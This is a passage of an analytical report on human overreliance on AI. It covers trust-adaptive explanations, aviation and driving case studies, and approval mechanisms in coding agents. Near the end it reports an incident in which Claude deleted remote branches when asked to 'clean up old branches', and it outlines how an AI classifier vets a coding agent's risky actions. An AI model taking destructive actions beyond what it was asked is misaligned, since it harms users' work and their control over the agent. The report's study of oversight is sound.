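So an explanation is most likely to help if it includes evidence that would look different if the answer were wrong and that the person can check quickly. If an agent flags a vehicle in drone footage, the sentence "the outline and wheel tracks suggest a military truck" could appear just as easily when the vehicle is a farm lorry. A sharp close-up beside a reference photograph gives the operator a better chance of seeing the mistake. This is only a hypothesis for such work, because the maze studies tested the idea on routes that anyone can check without expertise. The close-up would not help if it were taken at dusk and too dark to read. Similar images, which also let people compare, slightly increased the laypeople's overreliance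 on skin diagnoses.

### The person, the AI and the two together

To find out whether a person adds anything to an AI, researchers must also measure how well the AI does alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

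The drone example shows how this happens. With explanations, the operator gets 76 images right, compared with 60 alone and 80 for the software alone. The operator corrects 5 of the software's errors but rejects 9 of its right answers. To beat the software without correcting more errors, the operator would have to accept at least 26 of the 30 right answers on which they disagree. This becomes harder as the software improves. Suppose the software gets 95 images right, and the operator disagrees with it on 38 of those and on 3 of the 5 it gets wrong. An operator who corrected all three errors but rejected four of the 38 right answers would still do worse than the software.

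In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers from 420 of them. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results differed greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, but the pattern matches the earlier one even though the two sets of studies are almost entirely different.

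People also improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Explanations may help people judge the advice, but they may also just persuade people to follow it, which would improve results whenever the AI is better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link only for the comparison with people working alone. The experiments also differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

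They found a more encouraging link for teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Those teams did better compared both with people alone and with the better of the person and the AI. The students who sorted distorted pictures had gained from such a division when they let the program label the kinds it handled well.

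## Experiments that adapt support to the user's trust

Fixed explanations tend to move people towards the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. That might help someone who trusts the AI too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. Some researchers have therefore kept the agent's authority unchanged and adapted what people see to how much they seem to trust it. Drone software designed this way might show a sceptical operator its reasons for a flag, but show a trusting operator reasons to doubt the same flag.

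### Reasons at low trust, doubts at high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust by asking. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered each one alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The rating determined what came with the next problem:

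- **0 to 4:** a supporting explanation, which argued for the AI's answer in three or four sentences.
- **5 to 8:** only the answer and the confidence figure.
- **9 or 10:** a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a separate experiment, people at this level instead had to wait ten seconds before they could give a final answer.

Laypeople with degrees answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version for laypeople that overstated its confidence. GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

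In a preliminary experiment without explanations, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures, like those below, cover only problems on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Stated trust predicted behaviour better here than it did for the Army aviators, perhaps because people had just seen whether the AI was right.

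The table compares adaptive explanations with no explanations, at the trust levels that triggered an explanation. Each range covers the three settings: doctors, laypeople with one version of the AI, and laypeople with the other.

| Outcome | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Underreliance down 13–31% | Overreliance down 10–23% |
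| Underreliance plus overreliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The best results, which appear in the paper's abstract, were 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy. The results of a further test are probably more typical. Sixty people answered science questions with help from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, and adaptive explanations raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% when trust was low or high.

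The gain over a whole session would be smaller. If people are right 67% of the time and the AI 71%, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 43% of two-option questions. A gain of 9.4 percentage points on those questions would add about 4 points overall, and less if trust is often in the middle range.

The sum of the two error rates is a useful measure because it falls only when people get better at telling right advice from wrong. In the test with LLaMA, it fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. This means people accepted right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the explanations, and 31.8 points more often with them. The fixed explanations shown to the medical students brought no such improvement.

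Three limitations make the size of the effect uncertain. Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and few participants had many disputed problems at low or high trust. Earlier explanations could also change a person's later trust ratings, so the people who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who did so in another. Finally, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. No group at low trust had the same wait without an explanation, so the extra time may account for part of the benefit.

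Showing explanations on every problem helped less than adapting them to the user's trust. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, laypeople who trusted it did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them.

The ten-second pause when trust was high reduced people's overreliance on the AI for the science questions without giving them any new information. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

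### Estimating trust without asking

A drone operator can't rate the software after every flag, and often nobody knows right away whether the flag was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier problems, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. None scored above 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of low- or high-trust moments a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. At 0.5, a method might miss half of the low-trust moments and be wrong about half of those it reports. A system using these estimates could show a persuasive explanation to someone who already trusts it too much.

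Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred trust from behaviour instead. Participants counted as trusting the agent too much if they left it a task they could have done better themselves. They flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was 90% accurate in good weather but 50% accurate in a thunderstorm, while people were 80–90% accurate throughout. During the storm, participants got a warning if they chose the drone's inspection and had also done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. The text warning read "This choice might not be a good idea."

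| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Text | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Only the text led to significantly more manual inspection than no warning. It also made people significantly better at distinguishing potholes from clean road, on a measure that accounts for guessing, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The results cover 116 people and leave out another 78 who steered off the route and ran out of time.

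All the participants could see a gauge of the drone's reliability, but those without warnings mostly kept using the drone after the gauge dropped, which is a reason for caution about relying on a display alone. However, the software could time its warnings only because the experimenters had programmed in the fact that people did better than the drone in a storm. An agent with that information could instead hand the inspection to the operator. Also, no group saw the warning text as soon as the storm began, regardless of whether they were using the drone, so the experiment does not show that the software needed to monitor behaviour.

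*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that displaying reliability cues constantly can add to workload. It describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how likely a person is to rely on the agent with and without a cue, and uses the prediction to decide when to show one.

Giving someone wrong advice on purpose is a more direct test of overreliance. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, did this with logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. After two easy puzzles with wrong advice, they could tell with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the half of participants who overrelied more.

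In their second experiment, with 526 people, they withheld advice from overreliers whenever the AI was uncertain. Those overreliers scored 3 percentage points above the AI's accuracy, while overreliers who always saw advice first scored 3 points below it. Across all participants there was no significant gain, and participants who were not overreliers took 50.6 seconds per puzzle with support adapted to them, compared with 43.5 when advice always came first. The rule for overreliers had an unusual advantage because the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong, so withholding uncertain advice removed all the wrong advice.

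Planted errors are acceptable in training, or in work such as airport baggage screening, if people know to expect them. A deliberately wrong diagnosis for a real patient would be much harder to justify.

Support may work better when it adapts to something other than trust. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes two online experiments in which 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Software learned when to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer, based on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking and the AI's confidence. People who received this adaptive support made significantly more accurate choices than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation.

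### Making people finish the reasoning

Other designs, known as *cognitive forcing*, try to make everyone think harder, whatever their level of trust. For example, they may ask people to answer before seeing the advice, or show the advice only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs in a 199-person experiment and found that they reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. They also lowered user satisfaction, and they most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help.

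A *partial explanation* leaves some of the reasoning to the reader. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations on 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. All of them saw a suggested answer, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

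Full explanations probably helped because they made the answer easy to check, as in the maze experiments. Checking is harder when some of the reasoning is missing. Partial explanations might work better on tasks where a full explanation persuades people without helping them check the answer, as with the medical students, but neither experiment included such a task.

The question people are asked to consider also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people look for errors in an AI's plan for a piece of writing and in the resulting draft. People judged most accurately when given a prompt about the plan's assumptions. Accuracy was lower with both that prompt and what-if questions, lower still with no prompt, and lowest with what-if questions alone. Most of these differences were not significant, but they give no reason to think that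 more prompts are better.

### Advice during or after a person's own judgement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) varied when the AI's advice appeared. In three online experiments, with 80, 77 and 86 participants, people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. No other arrangement significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing the advice alongside the photographs.

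When people had to request the AI's answer, they requested it for 26.5% of the pairs and followed it more often than when they saw it automatically. In the second experiment, people always saw the answer, but for half of the pairs they had to request the similarity score behind it. They agreed with the AI less often when they had requested the score. People seem to have requested the answer when they were unsure and the score when they already doubted the answer.

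In the third experiment, one arrangement showed the AI's answer only if it contradicted the person's first decision.

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same error as the AI and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

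Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. This experiment showed the opposite trade-off. With delayed advice, people did significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, because the system gave no advice when the person and the AI had made the same error. A designer of a passport control system would want to know how many of those shared errors were false matches, since accepting an impostor may be the worst outcome.

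Time pressure can change which form of support works best. In a 316-person experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found that people under time pressure overrelied more, and answered faster, when advice came before their own answer. People without time pressure showed no such difference. In a separate 159-person experiment, people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. An operator may therefore still accept advice too quickly after a busy period ends.

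### Is it honest to argue against correct advice?

In the main experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, counter-explanations appeared when the person trusted the AI, whether or not its answer looked doubtful. Since the AI was usually right, most counter-explanations probably argued against correct advice. In one example, the AI correctly diagnosed laryngitis, then suggested that the patient might not be hoarse enough. Two doctors with the same patient could read opposite arguments if one had rated their trust in the AI at 3 and the other at 9.

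A counter-explanation still includes the AI's recommended answer, so it resembles a colleague playing devil's advocate and is much milder than a robot that fails on purpose to lower trust. The supporting explanations seem harder to defend, because the researchers told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each answer even if it didn't believe the answer was right, and the system showed the result to people whose distrust might have been justified.

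The test with LLaMA used a more honest method. The model worked through each question ten times, and the counter-explanation came from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, people saw no counter-explanation, so any doubt they did see had some basis in the model's own attempts. But the message that the AI was thinking was false, because no extra reasoning took place.

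Srinivasan and Thomason rightly recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. However, users who know that a rating of 9 triggers a pause or an objection can avoid both by entering 8.

### Time and habituation

The reading time needed to prevent one error depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the test with LLaMA, adaptive explanations at high trust prevented about 14 errors for every 100 disputed answers that were wrong. If each counter-explanation takes ten seconds to read, preventing an error takes about three and a half minutes of reading when one disputed answer in three is wrong, and about two hours when one in 100 is. Two hours may be worth spending to prevent a fatal misdiagnosis, but not to catch a misspelt file name. The estimate also leaves out any correct advice that people reject because of the counter-explanations.

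Researchers have tested trust-adaptive explanations, pauses and behaviour-triggered warnings mainly in short online sessions. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants typically took 15 to 20 minutes, and the pothole inspections lasted at most eight and a half minutes. The doctors were the only professionals in these tests, and no real patient depended on their answers.

Over months, people might start using a forced pause to look at another screen, or learn to ignore counter-explanations. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the system shows an objection whenever the user's trust is high, about 19 of every 20 objections will be to correct advice, and a doctor could reasonably stop reading them.

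## Case reports from fighter aircraft, air defence, airliners and cars

A missed error in those experiments could hurt nobody, but accident investigators and field researchers study work in which it can. Of the four systems below, the software that pulls fighter jets out of dives is a success. The other three are the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, and a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Only the car used machine learning; the others followed fixed rules. All four could act without an operator's approval, and the outcomes depended partly on what operators expected the systems to do.

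### A takeover that lasts seconds

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and in cloud the inner ear can give a false sense of which way is up. Such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin about the system it makes to prevent them.

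The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered service on F-16s in 2014. It combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict a collision. At the last moment, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Then it returns control to the pilot, who can also override it during a recovery or switch it off beforehand. This is adaptive autonomy triggered by a critical event, and the system doesn't need to estimate the pilot's workload or trust.

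Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to and a disoriented pilot may respond to wrongly. In the ask-or-act rule, sounding a warning is equivalent to asking the pilot, whose chance of catching the error, *d*, may be zero if they are unconscious.

The designers' harder problem was to avoid needless takeovers, which could ruin an attack or startle a pilot flying low on purpose. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

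Earlier efforts had defined a needless takeover by height above the ground, which works badly. If the software took over at 1,000 feet, a jet sinking at 100 feet per second would still have ten seconds before impact, and its pilot would probably object. A jet diving at 800 feet per second would have only 1.25 seconds, too little time to pull out. The designers therefore used time instead of height. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term *nuisance budget* for the time between the point where pilots would no longer object to a takeover and the last point where a recovery still clears the ground.

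The software acts when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Pilots told the researchers that it never pulled up sooner than they would have. An alert pilot will therefore normally have acted already, and if nobody has, something is probably wrong.

Few agents have such a convenient trigger. It works because engineers can calculate how an F-16 recovers from a dive, and because almost every pilot wants to avoid a crash. Drone software that selects a vehicle to follow has no similar point at which any competent operator would agree with its choice.

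### What F-16 pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, its familiar recovery manoeuvre, and two arrowheads on the cockpit display that move together as a takeover approaches. Koltai and colleagues report that, before flying with the system, some pilots trusted it more because they respected the engineers who built it. Elsewhere in the Air Force, the researchers encountered the belief that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system.

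Test pilots are a poor guide to other pilots, because many had spent years with the program. Soon after the system entered service, 142 operational F-16 pilots answered a survey about it. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) used their answers to test a standard theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. The answers supported the theory. But only about 12% of the respondents had experienced an activation at the time, so most were judging the system by its reputation, its display and the fact that it hadn't bothered them. The survey also couldn't establish causation, since pilots who had already accepted the system may have been more willing to call it useful.

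*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a plan for four years of research at bases including Hill in Utah, Aviano in Italy and Osan in South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's interviews with operational pilots. Pilots generally liked the system and kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, and news of lives saved raised their trust. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation.

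Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots trusted the system appropriately. Interviews are weak evidence for that, because they don't measure how often pilots relied on the system when they should not have. The same study found that the arrowheads could encourage such reliance by changing how pilots fly, because they show how much lower a pilot can go before the software takes over. Lyons and colleagues had raised the same worry about pilots who use a safety system as a combat tool. If pilots used the display this way, it would improve their mental model of the software but also increase the risk of a crash.

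The most recent count of saves comes from December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch told a conference that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's decision to install the system. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the same figures, so the count may be older than the talk. In two of the cases, Popular Science reports, pilots passed out over the same Nevada training range within six months of each other in 2020. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is preparing to install the system on two of its carrier aircraft.

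### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks airborne objects, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the software engages whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that operators have little time to deliberate, especially if several arrive together.

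On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, most likely because the transponder had lost power. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

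A person made that decision but had little information for checking the software's classification. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The board also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

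The crew's choice looks much worse in hindsight than it did given what was on their screen. If the symbol had been right, a delay could have killed them. In the ask-or-act rule, the penalty for checking, *c*, was therefore enormous, and *d* was small because they had so little independent information. Adding an approval prompt to such a system makes an operator responsible for a decision they can do little to improve.

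In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that the automatic mode could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". That sounds like a step before a decision to fire, but the software was still in automatic mode, so it fired without one. If this account is right, the safeguard failed because people didn't connect the state of the launchers with the mode of the software.

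In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, its main target, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the task force estimated that Patriot radars had observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, even an error rate of one in a million would produce two misidentifications.

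The task force described the operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attack, but in Iraq in 2003 there were few missiles and very many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, particularly emphasised training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that supervising such a system takes more expertise than operating it by hand, but that the Army had relied on routine drills. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about operators who take over only in the hardest situations.

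A level of autonomy can therefore suit one mission and not the next, even with the same software and crew. For Patriot, the relevant change was in the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft, which a trust questionnaire would not have detected.

### The 737 MAX and software missing from the manual

The Patriot crews at least knew that the software classified targets, but Boeing had not told airline pilots about the software that caused two of its aircraft to crash.

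The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it acted without the pilots' approval and without alerting them. It used one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, so a single bad reading could set it off. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again about five seconds after they let go.

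Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report a year later. A replacement sensor on the left side read 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the instruments on the two sides disagreed about speed and altitude. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it until he handed the controls to the first officer, who corrected too little, and the aircraft dived.

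The pilots' existing mental model probably made the fault harder to recognise. Pilots train for runaway trim, in which the tail keeps moving without a command, but MCAS moved the tail in bursts and stopped when the pilot used the trim switches. On older 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the tail from trimming the nose further down. Boeing had disabled that response for MCAS, so a pilot who tried it would have found that it didn't work and had no way of knowing why.

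This omission was deliberate. In 2016, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft. There was a case for leaving it out. MCAS was supposed to work in the background in rare conditions, pilots already have too much to memorise, and a checklist for runaway trim existed. A pilot following the checklist would move two switches to cut electric power to the tail trim, which would stop MCAS from moving it. On this view, pilots could respond to the symptom without knowing the cause.

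The argument depends on how quickly pilots recognise that symptom among others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety analysis in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but without simulating a failed angle sensor. The tests therefore omitted the resulting alarms, shaking column and conflicting instruments, which distracted the real crews. The Indonesian investigators similarly concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

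The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. They eventually used the two switches, flew on and landed safely in Jakarta. This crew had not read about MCAS either, so it was possible to recover without a correct mental model. But the captain's maintenance entry left out the shaking column and the use of the switches, and the next crew began the flight without that knowledge.

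After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the runaway-trim checklist, and Boeing soon told airlines about MCAS by name. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. Its crew also had a false angle reading, and they did move the switches. By then the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

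Investigators disagree about how much the second crew's performance contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report of 2022 concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high power. Both explanations can be true. The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew and still ran out of time, so a paragraph in the manual might not have saved the first flight. Knowing about the software also doesn't replace practising what to do when it fails. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020, it required simulator training as well as changes to MCAS. The system now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading.

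### The safety driver in Tempe

The operators in the earlier cases had too little information or too little time. In Tempe, Arizona, the operator of a test car had a clear task and could see the road, but was not watching it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road. The system could steer, brake and accelerate along a mapped route. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the collision from the car's records and footage from a camera that faced the driver.

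1. **5.6 seconds before impact**, the sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. It was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. With each new classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.
2. **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms.
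3. **0.2 seconds before impact**, the delay ended. The software sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, because its settings no longer allowed hard braking once a crash was unavoidable.
4. **At about 39 miles per hour**, the car hit her. Vasquez had looked up about a second earlier, and took hold of the wheel just before the impact.

Like the F-16's designers, Uber had tried to prevent needless interventions with a delay. The F-16 software waits while a recovery is still possible and acts before it becomes impossible. Uber's one-second delay came too late, after the software had detected an emergency that left no time to spare. Uber expected the safety driver to respond during it, but nobody had set the delay by measuring how long a driver needs to notice that the software isn't braking.

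Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so the two systems would not interfere with each other. Vasquez was therefore the only safeguard if the software misjudged a pedestrian. She would have had to see Herzberg, predict that the car would not stop, and brake within a few seconds, without an alert. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

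For about a third of the time the car was moving, Vasquez had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The investigators also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cameras recorded drivers' faces, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

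The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, so Vasquez had not yet reached the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited. She more likely looked away because she had learned from earlier drives that doing so had no bad consequences. When the car makes no error, a safety driver gets no feedback on her monitoring, and the drive usually ends the same way whether or not she watches the road.

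The phone is only part of the explanation, even though Uber's rules forbade it and most people would condemn its use. Uber depended on a person's attention and had the cameras to measure it every night at little expense, but it learned of the problem only when someone died.

### Disasters and saves as evidence

A case report can prove that a mechanism occurs in real work. The Lion Air crash showed that trained airline pilots can fail to use two switches within several minutes, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. Reports also uncover combinations that an experimenter would probably not think to test, such as a launcher order that is harmless in one mode and lethal in another. And they show how decisions made years earlier, such as a setting in Uber's software or a sentence left out of Boeing's manual, affect the operator.

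Case reports are much worse at showing how often any of this happens. Investigators write reports on crashes, but not on the nights when a safety driver looked up in time. We can't tell from the Tempe report whether one driver in two or one in fifty watched a phone. Even when a rate is available, it may rest on a guess about how people will behave. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. According to the House committee, the FAA assumed for this estimate that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault in those months, one landed. Three crews are far too few to estimate a rate, and two of them flew before the warning went out, but their outcomes don't support a figure of 99%.

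Accounts of celebrated saves have the opposite bias. The F-16 figures come from the manufacturer and the armed forces, who are proud of the system, and the figures differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that it saved 15 people, including pilots of F-22 fighters, which have a version of the system.

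Part of the difference comes from what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one, following a separate Defense Department analysis. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft without a takeover. In the other, the software took control at 4,520 feet above the Pacific. The F-16 version acts at the last moment for a recovery, which incidentally makes its saves easier to believe. The F-22 version acts at a minimum altitude chosen by the pilot, so it is harder to be sure that the pilot would have crashed.

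Even when a save is undisputed, the system's net benefit also depends on how many pilots flew lower because they felt protected and how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design target based on past accidents. Crash rates per flying hour before and after 2014, for aircraft with and without the system, would be better evidence than a list of saves.

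A report also cannot establish what would have happened with a different design. Requiring manual approval would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, since nobody had ordered the battery to fire. But a crew did approve the attack on the Tornado, and in a war with more missiles a slower procedure might have killed more people than it saved. Simulation can sometimes help. Uber later ran its revised software on the Tempe scene and told the NTSB that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, such a test is easier to pass when engineers already know where the pedestrian will appear, and a change that fixes one scene may cause needless braking in others.

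The least visible cases may be the most informative. On a single flight, the crew who landed in Jakarta dealt with the faulty sensor, the shaking control column and the repeated nose-down movements, and applied the successful remedy. If a mechanic had found the fault that night, hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of the flight.

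## Usage data from AI coding agents

Unlike accident investigators, the companies that make coding agents can study millions of uneventful sessions. Their data show how often people approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or turn off its approval prompts.

### How a coding agent asks permission

A programmer might ask an agent to speed up a web page. The agent reads some files, edits two of them and then needs to run a command that installs new software. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval before every edit and command. The programmer could allow the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about that kind of command.

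OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can edit files and run commands freely. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the user can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the session.

A programmer can also approve a plan that the agent writes before it starts work. One decision then covers dozens of actions, but the plan may omit an important detail. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program), and it issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine because it would not have specified which copies Claude would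 delete.

The remaining option is an automated check, in which a separate AI model judges risky actions in place of the user. OpenAI describes its version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who decides but not what the sandbox allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the Claude Code version works:

1. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can easily undo.
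2. A fast filter examines every other action and flags anything suspicious.
3. A slower pass reasons about the flagged actions and blocks those it judges dangerous.

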